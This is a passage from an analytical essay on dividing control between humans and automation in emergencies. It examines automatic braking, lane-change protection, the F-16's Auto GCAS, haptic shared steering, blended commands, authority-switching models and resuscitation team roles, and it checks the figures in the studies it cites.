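| 60% | 564 | 376 | 26 times |
| 90% | 846 | 94 | 105 times |

The case for automatic braking is weaker if drivers nearly always respond, because braking then prevents few additional accidents but causes just as many needless stops. The case is strongest if the driver is unconscious. The reliability of the check on the driver does not affect the last column, because it scales true and false activations equally.

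The table does not show that the response rate depends on false alarms. Inagaki and Sheridan worry that wrong warnings will make drivers distrust the system, and a driver who has heard ten false warnings for each true one may respond to fewer than 60% of them. A poor detector would then make warnings less effective both by missing dangers and by leading drivers to ignore the warnings they get. Real rates of false braking have to be measured in cars on the road, and the field results for automatic emergency braking cover these.

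### Blocking what the driver is doing

In the commission case, a lane change into the path of a faster car, the computer works in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver is about to change lanes, and checks the traffic only if it finds them. It then has three options:

P(warning prevents accident) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up|warning)

P(soft protection prevents accident) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up|soft protection)

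P(hard protection prevents accident) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Hard protection, in which the car temporarily ignores the driver's steering, prevents the most accidents, for the same reason that automatic braking did. The equations do not show whether soft protection prevents more accidents than a warning, because that depends on whether a stiffening steering wheel changes more drivers' minds than a sound does, which only an experiment can determine.

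All three options are wrong equally often. When the lane is clear, the computer wrongly treats a proper lane change as unsafe with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), whichever option the designers chose. The options differ in what the driver loses when this happens.

| Support | The lane change is dangerous | The lane was clear after all |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Prevents the accident if the driver listens | The driver is annoyed and changes lanes |
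| Soft protection | Prevents the accident if the driver does not push through | The driver has to push harder to change lanes |
| Hard protection | Prevents the accident | The driver cannot change lanes |

Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can make P("U"|S) very small here. Engineers tend to prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. Drivers also disagree about which gaps are safe, so a threshold that suits a cautious driver will seem wrong to a confident one.

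The computer may also wrongly predict that the driver is about to change lanes. A warning would then be a nuisance. Soft or hard protection might go unnoticed if it came without a sound, because a driver feels it only when turning the wheel. In one version of this error, the computer also misreads a clear lane. Inagaki and Sheridan treat this version as negligible because two independent failures rarely coincide. If each had a probability of 1% and they were independent, both would happen together once in 10,000 times. If a single fault caused both, they could happen together as often as once in 100 times. The independence assumption therefore matters more for lane changes than for braking, where the car can detect the driver's action directly from the pedal.

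The model also leaves out something that counts in favour of soft protection. A driver who pushes through a stiff wheel may have seen something that the sensors missed, such as an obstacle in the present lane. If drivers push through mostly when they are right, soft protection sorts good lane changes from bad ones, which hard protection cannot do. If drivers push through just as readily when they are wrong, it sorts nothing. To compare the two properly, one would need to know how often drivers give up a safe lane change as well as how often they give up a dangerous one, and the equations contain only the second number. (Cases in which the machine was the one in the wrong belong to the discussion of disagreement.)

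### What drivers accepted in the simulator

Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Yoshitomo Nagai tested both cases in a driving simulator on a moving base. Their paper *Support by Warning or by Action* (2007) compares an audible warning, automatic control and no support. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) gives crash counts for what appears to be the same experiment.

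Ten students aged 21 to 24, all regular drivers, drove at about 80 km/h on a simulated motorway. Every three seconds they heard a simple sum and had to answer aloud, which imitated distracted driving. In one scenario, a lane closure made the participant change lanes while a faster car approached in the blind spot. In another, a lane closure made a faster car cut in front of the participant, and that car then braked sharply. Under automatic control, the system steered to cancel the lane change in the first scenario and braked in the second. Each scenario contained two such events, so there were 20 chances to crash under each condition.

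| Support | Crashes when changing lanes | Crashes when another car cut in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Warning | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Automatic control | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Both kinds of support helped a great deal in the lane changes. In the braking scenario, only the difference between automatic braking and no support was statistically significant. Every participant drove without support first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The gap between one crash and three is too small to show that the warning was better than the steering block.

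For lane changes, drivers rated the warning and the steering block as about equally effective but found the warning more acceptable (p = 0.018). For braking, they rated the warning and automatic braking about the same in both effectiveness and acceptability. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that a warning was preferable in the lane-change scenario and automatic braking in the braking scenario.

Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they could not do or had failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that prohibits what they want to do. The ratings fit this explanation, but they also fit another, that the steering block startled people. The 2007 paper reports that participants accepted automation that started by itself as long as it could not surprise them. A wheel that suddenly turns against the driver's hands is probably more surprising than brakes that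 come on when a car has just cut in.

These explanations call for different designs. If drivers dislike being blocked, they need a way to override the machine, but if they dislike the surprise, a clear signal might be enough, even with a hard block. We cannot tell from ten students in one simulator which explanation is right, and both may be.

The three crashes under the steering block are also hard to reconcile with the model. According to Inagaki and Sheridan, the simulated computer made no errors in reading the traffic or the driver. With perfect readings, the equation for hard protection gives a 100% chance of avoiding the accident. Something outside the equation must have gone wrong, perhaps the timing or the strength of the steering.

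A later experiment, reported in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008), replaced the hard block with a soft one. Warnings and soft protection both worked, but warnings sometimes failed to keep the driver safe, and soft protection worked less well when drivers reasoned wrongly about an uncertain situation. A driver who feels the wheel stiffen and sees no danger can conclude that the system is mistaken and keep turning it. Inagaki observes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection to hard, even though it prevents fewer errors.

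### Whether drivers would stop paying attention

A more serious objection is that people may drive less carefully if they know the car will brake for them. Japanese regulators were concerned about this, and Inagaki wrote in 2011 that this was why emergency braking in Japan was designed to make collisions less severe rather than to avoid them.

Inagaki thinks the danger is smaller than it looks, and distinguishes overtrust, a mistaken belief that a system is trustworthy, from overreliance, the decision to depend on it because of that belief. Drivers who use a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead see it work every day, which encourages trust, and depending on it frees them to attend to other things. Most drivers hardly ever see an automatic emergency brake work, however. It operates for only a few seconds, too short a time to use for anything else, and a driver who depends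 on it has no time to intervene if it fails. Inagaki concludes that even a driver who overtrusts the brake would not risk their life by relying on it.

This argument is persuasive about the emergency itself, but it seems to misidentify the benefit of relying on automatic braking. The driver benefits by being able to look at a phone for the whole journey, not by saving two seconds during the emergency, and the risk on any one trip is small enough to ignore. If many drivers did this, dangerous moments would become more common, but their frequency is fixed in the model, so it cannot capture the increase.

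### How a fighter jet pulls itself up

Fighter aircraft are the clearest working example of a machine that acts when the human does not. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they faint in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. To prevent these crashes, Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014.

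The system could have come much earlier. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that it worked by the early 1990s, but that the programme stopped. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, reviewed the accident study behind the programme and found that it lacked denominators, such as hours flown. He obtained the flying hours and checked the accident reports again. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft had nothing to do with combat or mechanical failure. The pilots had reacted too slowly to avoid the ground, or had been unable to react.

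The system is entirely software on newer F-16s, whose flight controls are already digital. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at AFRL, explained to Air Force Magazine how it works. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation place the aircraft on the map, and the software draws a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to escape at that instant. The software intervenes only when this path is about to touch the profile. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five g (five times the force of gravity) and gives control back to the pilot.

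So a jet can dive straight at a mountainside without triggering the system, as long as it still has room to avoid it. A system triggered at a fixed minimum altitude would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and might still act too late in a steep, fast dive.

### Why it waits until the last moment

Test pilots flew towards the ground at many dive and bank angles to find out how long the system could wait before acting. They did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which is too late for a pilot to recover without help but early enough for the computer.

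Waiting until the last second avoids having to guess the person's intention, a problem that makes the lane change so difficult. For most of a dive, a pilot aiming at a target looks the same from outside as one who has fainted, and software that had to guess between them would often be wrong. But a pilot who can see the ground will pull up before the last second, so if the aircraft is still diving then, the pilot almost certainly does not mean to be. The software only has to work out how much time is left to pull up, which is easier than judging intention.

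The designers worked to three rules, which Shapiro lists in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation without setting it off.
3. Prevent collisions.

Saving aircraft is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among the rules. Acting a second earlier might save a few more aircraft, but it would also interrupt pilots who had the situation under control, which the second rule forbids. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some accidents in exchange for very few false activations.

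This view came partly from experience. The F-16 had already had six warning systems, and Burns told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they tended to come too early, so annoyed pilots ignored them or switched them off.

A warning could do little for a pilot who has fainted. A pilot who faints under high g-forces is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and then needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Shapiro describes a student who fainted in a turn of more than eight g and fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. The instructor shouted at the student over the radio to recover, but it did not help. The student had less than four seconds to live when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. In the model,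 this pilot had practically zero probability of acting on a warning, which corresponds to the top row of the table above.

### Whether the pilot can refuse

The pilot formally keeps final authority over Auto GCAS, and can disable or override it. Before the system acts, chevrons converge on the cockpit display and a warning sounds. But nobody could weigh up a decision in the last 0.8 seconds, so pilots mostly exercise their authority beforehand, by leaving the system on.

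A conscious pilot can also help with the recovery. The first pilot the system saved also pulled back on the stick, reached seven g and levelled out roughly 1,300 feet higher than the software alone would have. This partly answers Billings, who objected to computers that stop pilots from exceeding normal limits in an emergency, because Auto GCAS sets a minimum pull for the escape and the pilot can pull harder.

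### How many aircraft it has saved

The US Air Force credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (The Aviationist, April 2022) reported that count, and the same outlet was still giving it in November 2025, so the true number may be higher by now. The 12 F-16s carried 13 pilots, more than the ten lives the Air Force had once forecast the system would save over the F-16's entire remaining service.

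Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the system, so counts can differ. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 cases as saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of them, over Alaska in 2020, a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. The F-22 has a simpler version of the system, which uses a preset altitude and does not scan the terrain.

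AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system, which AFRL developed, can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. The flight tests are better evidence that the manoeuvre works, with 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights and no failures. But a system that fails about once in 560 recoveries would still have a 5% chance of completing 1,670 without a failure. The tests also used healthy test pilots, who are not the people the system is for.

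The US Navy has been slower to adopt an automatic system. In November 2025 its Super Hornets still only warned their pilots, although the Navy had acknowledged that such a system could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will now begin installing one. Older Hornets are getting a related system in 2026, which levels the wings and pulls up only after the pilot has missed every warning. It cannot control the engines because those aircraft have manual throttles. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes 16 flights over desert and mountains to check that the system would not activate unnecessarily.

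### Why an empty sky makes this easy

Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a machine should sometimes act first, but it works under unusually favourable conditions. The ground does not move, the computer has a map of it, and up is nearly always a safe direction. When the manoeuvre ends, the aircraft is climbing with its wings level, so a pilot who is still dazed has some time to recover. A car that has braked to a halt in a motorway lane is in a much worse position.

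A mistaken pull-up also does little harm if nothing is above the aircraft, beyond spoiling an attack run and giving the pilot an unpleasant few seconds. With the invented numbers in the cost example, automatic action was justified for an unconscious pilot if a crash was only about ten times as bad as the extra harm of a false activation. Losing a fighter and its pilot is far worse than that. A car that brakes for no reason, by contrast, may be hit from behind by a lorry.

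The advantage is smaller in crowded airspace and for less agile aircraft. A heavily loaded transport plane may not be able to climb over a mountain, so AFRL has looked at turning it to the side instead. In close formation, the pull-up that saves one jet could drive it into another. AFRL therefore developed a much more complicated companion system to prevent collisions between aircraft. It chooses from nine manoeuvres, one of which locks the pilot out of the controls until the danger has passed, and the two aircraft have to exchange data continuously to coordinate their directions. A combined system passed its flight tests in 2017. But it needs a fast, encrypted link between aircraft, and when AFRL described the project ahead of further tests planned for 2022, no suitable link was ready for service.

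## The view that control should be shared or negotiated

When Auto GCAS pulls a jet away from the ground, it takes over all the flying from the pilot and hands it back a few seconds later. Some researchers think an abrupt switch like this is itself dangerous, at least when the machine may fail and the person is supposed to catch the failure. David Abbink and Mark Mulder of Delft University of Technology and Frank Flemisch, then at the German Aerospace Center, proposed that human and machine should steer together, so that each is already involved if it has to take over.

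### Why a sudden switch could be dangerous

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, observe that engineers find it easiest to give a task entirely to either the human or the machine. Such designs usually handle the worst case by alerting the operator that they are now in full control. A driver who gets that alert has to work out what is happening and start steering at the same time, after a long period of supervision that may have dulled their attention and skill.

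In the debate published by de Winter and colleagues, Abbink blames these problems on the decision to trade control, since the same software could share it instead. Abbink expects the problems to be worse in cars than in airliners, because drivers have less training and much less time. The argument applies mainly to cars that steer themselves while the driver supervises. It does not cover automatic emergency braking, because Abbink, like Inagaki, thinks that drivers will not rely on it. Abbink would also accept trading control once car makers take responsibility for what their automation does.

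Flemisch models shared control on horse riding, which *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) proposed as a guide for designers. The rider can direct nearly every step with a tight rein or leave most of the work to the horse with a loose one. Either way, rider and horse can each feel what the other is about to do. De Winter, who argued for trading control in the debate, replied that riding takes considerable skill and injures many people.

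Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, tested the idea in a driving simulator. Ten people used a sidestick to steer along a winding road with a 50 km/h limit. At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning sounded. Five had been driving on a "loose rein", with the stick supplying most of the force while they added the rest. They all stayed on the road, though some strayed into the opposite lane. The other five had been using full automation, and they all left the road.

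If the two arrangements were equally safe, all five failures among the ten drivers would fall in one group only about once in 126 times. The difference is probably real, although Flemisch and colleagues call their data preliminary. Its cause is less clear, because the drivers on the loose rein had to keep a hand on the stick while the others could let go. People who trade control with their hands in place might do better than those five did.

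### How human and machine steer one wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor applies force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it, and the wheel's position still determines where the car goes. The motor acts like a spring, pulling the wheel toward an angle the computer has calculated, and it pulls harder the further the driver turns from that angle. The wheel settles where the forces balance, so the driver can always overpower the motor as long as it is weaker than a person's arms. Soft protection works the same way but only when the car detects a danger, whereas haptic shared control usually runs throughout the drive.

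The main design decision is how stiff to make the spring, because a stiffer spring gives the driver more help but makes the computer's mistakes harder to correct. One experiment, described below, used a weak setting of 5.96 newton metres per radian and a strong one of 18.46. Holding the wheel half a radian (about 29 degrees) away from the computer's angle takes about 3 newton metres on the weak setting and 9.2 on the strong one, in addition to the torque needed to overcome the wheel's ordinary self-centring.

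Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment in which shared steering improved lane-following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on the driver's eyes by 29%. De Winter thinks such gains are modest and points to a simulator study on a narrow road in which drivers strayed from the lane centre by 7.4 cm on average with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it. Full automation can keep to a lane more precisely than drivers with or without shared steering, so the case for sharing depends on what happens when something goes wrong.

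### A comparison with one second to act

In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested 48 drivers in a simulator at a constant 60 km/h. Pedestrians, deer or vehicles came onto the road from the right, leaving about one second to avoid them, and the automation steered left around them. For 16 drivers, the steering wheel had no effect during the manoeuvre, so control was traded rather than shared. Another 16 shared the wheel with a strong motor, and the last 16 shared it with a motor about a third as strong.

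The automation correctly handled eight obstacles for each driver, then failed without warning in the final trial. For half of each group it ignored an obstacle, and for the other half it steered into oncoming traffic although the road ahead was clear.

| What the automation did | Crashes, machine alone | Crashes, shared with strong motor | Crashes, shared with weak motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
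| Failed to act | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Steered into oncoming traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Drivers who could influence the wheel spoiled some manoeuvres that the machine would have completed, but with the weak motor most of them could also recover from a wrong one. Those with the strong motor said they recognised the mistake but could not overpower the wheel in time, so their ability to override it was little practical use. Only eight drivers per cell faced the failures, and the differences when the automation failed to act could be due to chance (p = 0.147).

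De Winter used these results to argue for trading control. If the automation steers wrongly in 1% of emergencies, 1,000 emergencies would produce 10 crashes with the automation alone, 55 with the strong motor and 228 with the weak one. Trading would still produce slightly fewer crashes if the automation were wrong a quarter of the time.

This calculation is flawed because the wrong manoeuvres in the experiment took place on a clear road. They are false activations, and their number does not depend on how many emergencies there are. If there were ten false activations for every real emergency, about the ratio in the invented braking example above, a thousand emergencies would come with 10,000 false activations. Trading control to the machine alone would then lead to 10,000 crashes, while the weak motor would lead to about 3,977, with 227 in real emergencies and 3,750 from false activations.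 On the experiment's crash rates, trading is the best of the three options only if there are fewer than about 36 false activations for every 100 real emergencies. A system with as high a threshold for acting as Auto GCAS might meet that standard, but one that acts more readily would not.

One result counts against Abbink's side. Drivers whose wheel had been disconnected took no longer than the others to resume control after the manoeuvre (p = 0.348). A switch of a few seconds does not seem to disorient an alert driver. But these drivers had been steering until the obstacle appeared, so the experiment does not test what happens after an hour of supervising.

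*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of failures during automated driving. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road. In every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In the shared mode, the driver and a motor both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the traded mode, the driver gained full control by applying more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, and the automation began to take control back after the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

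Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner when they shared control, but George and colleagues detected the start of a reaction differently in the two modes, which could explain part of the gap. Sharing also left more time to spare before a collision, which is a fairer measure, but the difference was smaller, at 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.03). The traded mode also lacked the warnings that a real car might give.

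These experiments are consistent with each other. Sharing control helps when the machine is wrong and does harm when it is right, so its value depends on how good the machine is. *CoNav Chair* (2025) tested a powered wheelchair with weak automation. The chair had 158 collisions when driving itself, 27 when the user drove and 18 when they shared control. The difference between 27 and 18 was not statistically significant, so most of the safety probably came from the user.

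### Boundaries inside the patient

Surgical robots can share control through virtual fixtures, boundaries that exist only in software. Abbink and colleagues trace the idea to Rosenberg's work in 1993, which they think may be the first instance of haptic shared control.

Suppose the software marks a no-go zone around a large artery. The instrument follows the surgeon's hand as usual until it nears the zone, where the handle starts to push back, more strongly as the distance shrinks. A soft boundary gives way if the surgeon pushes hard enough, while a rigid one stops any further movement towards the artery, which makes it a form of hard protection. A force limit similarly lets the robot follow the surgeon's hand but stops it from pressing on tissue harder than a set amount. One of Rosenberg's boundaries, which resisted movement without blocking it, improved operators' performance by up to 70%.

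A boundary suits surgery because it works without anyone having to react. A rigid boundary can stop an instrument that moves too fast for a supervising surgeon to stop in time, like the one in the rabbit experiments. A boundary also causes few conflicts, since the surgeon is completely free until the instrument nears it.

But the software has to know where the artery is. If it has misaligned the scan with the patient, or the tissue has moved since, the boundary will be in the wrong place and may block a safe movement and leave the artery exposed. The surgeon also needs a quick way to switch off a rigid boundary, because if the artery tears, they may have to enter the no-go zone at once to clamp it.

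### How averaging two good decisions can cause a crash

In a third form of sharing, called blending, software combines the two parties' commands after the person has given theirs. In its simplest form:

blended command = w × human command + (1 − w) × machine command

The weight w ranges from 0, where the machine has complete control, to 1, where the human does. Abbink and colleagues object that the person cannot tell what the machine has added and that the vehicle seems to respond differently from one moment to the next.

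Blending can also turn two good decisions into a bad one. Suppose a car and an obstacle are each two metres wide, so the centre of the car must pass at least two metres to one side of the obstacle's centre. The driver steers for a point 2.5 m to the left, and the machine for a point 2.5 m to the right. Either path is safe. Counting left as negative, the blends are:

| Weight on the driver | Where the car passes | Result |
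|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × (−2.5) + 0.5 × 2.5 = 0 m | hits the obstacle head-on |
| 0.7 | 0.7 × (−2.5) + 0.3 × 2.5 = −1 m | hits it off-centre |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × (−2.5) + 0.1 × 2.5 = −2 m | just clears it |

The blend is safe only if one party has at least 90% of the weight, which is almost the same as giving that party full control. Opposing inputs can also cancel out on a shared steering wheel, because equal forces in opposite directions hold it straight. But the driver can feel the opposing force and give way if there is time.

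One remedy is to assign control according to how firmly the driver steers. In simulations for *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), the automation yields when the driver steers firmly enough and takes over when the driver's input is too weak to avoid the obstacle. This prevents a stalemate, but a frightened driver can steer firmly in the wrong direction.

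Another remedy is to combine the person's and the robot's preferences before choosing a path. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, did this for a telepresence robot, a camera on wheels that a distant user steers. Users of an earlier version had complained of "fighting against the robot", because it went back to its own path as soon as they stopped correcting it. In the new version, moving the joystick makes the planner rank paths on that side higher, and the planner then picks a single path around the obstacles instead of averaging left and right. In two simulator studies of 20 people each, this worked about as efficiently as switching between manual and automatic control, but it did not significantly reduce the users' workload. Neither study involved an emergency, and the controls had a one-second delay, so the studies provide little evidence about speed.

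### Calculating when to switch

Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois propose a model in which only one party has control at a time, and the two cooperate by calculating when a switch would lower their joint costs. They avoid blending the two parties' control because it depends on guessing the person's intention correctly and needs the person's input at every moment.

Suppose the machine has control. Let D be the future cost that human control would save, h the human's cost of switching (such as the effort of refocusing attention), a the machine's cost of switching, and p the probability that a human override takes effect. Each party can act or do nothing. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* gives the cost of each combination, which becomes simpler if we subtract the cost of leaving the machine in control:

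| Human | Machine | Who has control next | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | Machine | 0 |
| Does nothing | Offers a handover | Machine | a |
| Overrides | Does nothing | Human, with probability p | h − pD |
| Takes over | Offers a handover | Human, for certain | h + a − D |

An unanswered offer costs something and achieves nothing, so it is never the best choice. Comparing the other three gives these conditions:

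1. An override is better than staying if h − pD is below 0, which means D > h/p.
2. An agreed handover is better than staying if h + a − D is below 0, which means D > h + a.
3. An agreed handover is better than an override if h + a − D is below h − pD, which means D > a/(1 − p).

When h = 2 and a = 4, a reliable override lets the human act earlier and without the machine's cooperation. If overrides usually work (p = 0.8), the human should override once D exceeds 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5, and an agreed handover becomes preferable only above 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20. If they usually fail (p = 0.2), an override is not worth attempting until D exceeds 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10, but an agreed handover is worthwhile above 2 + 4 = 6, so the machine should keep control up to 6 and then hand over by agreement.

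The published rule gives a different answer in the second case. It sets the threshold for an agreed handover at a/(1 − p), which is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5. But if D is 5.5, a handover is worse than leaving the machine in control by 2 + 4 − 5.5 = 0.5. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) misses this because its proof compares the handover only with an override, not with leaving the machine in control. With these values, the error matters only when p is below one third, where the rule would hand control over too early.

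The papers also define p differently. In *Flip-Team* it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which might depend on a slow interface. In the other paper it is mainly the person's inclination to intervene. This affects the result because a person who never tries to override incurs no switching cost. Under the second definition, the expected cost of relying on an override would be p(h − D), and relying on it would be worthwhile whenever D exceeds h, however small p is. The formula h/p therefore applies only when p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

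### What the quadrotor test leaves unmeasured

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target height. Over 1,000 runs, their policy had an average penalty of 40.5, against 43.2 when the "human" always had control and 45.6 when the machine always did. Those are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives them as 35% and 47%. Calling in the human whenever the error was large, a simple rule that many designers would try first, did worst, at 55.3.

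A second control program stood in for the human. It corrected errors faster but at a higher cost. The researchers set p by hand at 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4. Each run lasted three seconds, and control could change every tenth of a second. The model leaves out takeover time, which is usually the main difficulty in an emergency. A run was barely longer than the average takeover time for drivers, so a real person might have gained control just as it ended.

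Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating p by counting how often people override the machine, and leave measurements on real operators to later work. Counting is practical for a task that people repeat every day, but a driver may face only one or two real emergencies in a lifetime, and behaviour in ordinary driving could be a poor guide to behaviour in an emergency.

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) describe earlier transfer-of-control strategies that weigh the quality of a person's decision against the delay and the burden of coordination, with extensions for time-critical tasks. They also point out that referring a decision to a person does not help if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it.

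### When nobody acts

Every form of shared control requires a person who is able to take part. A steering motor weak enough for a driver to overpower may be too weak to save a driver who has fainted, and the weight of a slumped body on the wheel could overpower it too. The pilots whom Auto GCAS rescued while they were unconscious could not have shared control.

Holding the wheel does not guarantee attention either. Bastiaan Petermeijer, who judged the debate between Abbink and de Winter, warns that after long use a driver may be "hands-on" but "mind-off", and found little evidence that sharing control prevents this. Abbink and colleagues had conceded in 2011 that the long-term benefits were largely untested. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* notes that most tests with drivers take place in simulators and few in real vehicles. Drivers may also offset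 some of the safety gain by driving faster. In one simulator study that de Winter cites, they drove at 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without it.

Sharing control can also leave each party waiting for the other. When a driver follows the computer's path closely, the motor has nothing to correct and the wheel feels much as it would with the system switched off. A driver who feels no push may conclude that the road is clear, or that the car will deal with the obstacle. If designers have programmed the car to let an attentive driver act first, it will wait too. One of George's participants reported feeling less responsible because the car might finish the manoeuvre without help.

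*Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) proposes that software should judge both who has the initiative and whether the two parties' intentions agree. The distinction is sensible because driver and car may both intend to avoid an obstacle while neither starts to turn. But even if the software detects this, one of them still has to act in time. If the driver hasn't acted by the deadline, the machine must, which means trading control rather than sharing it.

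A gradual transfer does not solve this, because it takes time. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) describes a controller that gradually passes authority to the driver of a car that has been following others automatically. The controller avoids the hard braking that came with a direct takeover, but drivers typically need up to ten seconds to settle in, and the car in the worked example had about a second and a half.

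Petermeijer proposes trading control where the surroundings are simple or the machine can give long notice, and sharing it where the machine's limits are unclear and a driver may have to correct it quickly. On that basis, automatic emergency braking (AEB) should stay as it is, since it is fairly easy to establish that a crash is imminent and that braking is the right response. A car could share the steering during ordinary driving, to keep the driver involved, and still brake by itself in the last second. Adding automatic emergency steering would be harder, because a sudden turn of the wheel can injure the driver's hands, and software would have to decide in a fraction of a second whether the driver or the computer had chosen the better direction to swerve.

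## The view that authority should follow a team protocol, as in resuscitation

Hospital resuscitation teams try to settle who has authority before an emergency begins. Each member's role carries certain decisions, and machines already make some of them. By contrast, a car that had to choose between its driver's swerve and its own would be settling authority during the emergency. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether humans or machines should have the last word in general, because the answer can differ for reading a heart rhythm, giving chest compressions and deciding when to stop.

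### Who decides what when a heart stops

In a typical team, one person gives chest compressions, another looks after the patient's breathing, another operates the defibrillator, and others give drugs and keep time. The leader normally does none of these jobs and stands back to watch the whole team. A leader who inserts a breathing tube has to look down the patient's throat and may not notice that the compressions have become too shallow.

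A resuscitation team is often made up of whoever is on duty. Soar, Böttiger and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Advanced Life Support*, warn that teams can make errors when people don't know each other's roles or who is leading. They recommend that team members meet at the start of each shift to introduce themselves and assign roles, although they say the effect on patients is uncertain.

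Some authority in these guidelines depends on skill. Only rescuers with a high success rate, which the experts put at over 95% within two attempts, should try to insert a breathing tube. Only those who can identify a heart rhythm within five seconds should use a manual defibrillator. A senior doctor who is out of practice should therefore leave these jobs to a junior colleague who is not. Under the guidelines, any member of the hospital's staff should also be able to call for help, start chest compressions and attach an automated defibrillator before the team arrives.

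Teams pass on orders by closed-loop communication. The leader asks a particular nurse for one milligram of adrenaline, and the nurse repeats the drug and dose, gives it, and reports that it has been given. The leader can catch a mishearing from the repetition, and knows from the report that the order has been carried out. Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, point out that errors can still occur when several people talk at once or distraught relatives interrupt.

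Many hospitals also teach a rule for challenging a superior. A nurse who thinks the leader is about to make a serious mistake says so, repeats the warning if there is no adequate answer, and, if that fails, stops the procedure or calls someone more senior. The rule came from aviation, where a pilot who gets no response to two challenges takes the controls. It covers a case that human-centred automation leaves open, in which a surgeon ignores a nurse's warning. The system in the older Hornets follows a similar sequence, warning the pilot before it pulls the aircraft up.

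A nurse may know the rule and still be afraid to use it. In *Coordinating Clinical Teams*, Taylor, Lee and colleagues (2019) write that nurses who speak up about a physician's mistake often suffer for it and are discouraged from speaking up again. They add that checklists and team training have made care safer, but too few hospitals and staff have adopted them, and much of the criticism of these measures comes from people at the top of the hierarchy.

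### Whether teamwork training helps

The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), the chapter on training in its resuscitation guidelines, recommends that courses for health professionals teach teamwork explicitly. In 12 of 14 randomised trials, people who had this training did better at the end of the course on skills such as communication, leadership and managing the workload. Only three trials tested people again later, and two of them still found an improvement.

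The benefit for technical work, such as giving a drug quickly, is less clear. Seven of 13 studies found an improvement in at least one measure, but this is weak evidence because a study that takes many measures has a fair chance of finding one that improves by luck. Another trial, with 453 professionals, tested a script for the discussion after a simulated emergency. The script improved leadership and knowledge but not clinical performance.

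The evidence on patient outcomes is even weaker. Soar and colleagues cite research that links leadership training to better outcomes, but its certainty is very low. Clear roles are unlikely to do harm, and confusion about who is leading plainly can. But a protocol won't necessarily work just because a hospital has written one.

### What defibrillators already decide

A shock can help a quivering heart, but not one with no electrical activity. The user or the device has to tell the two apart, and defibrillators differ in how they divide that decision.

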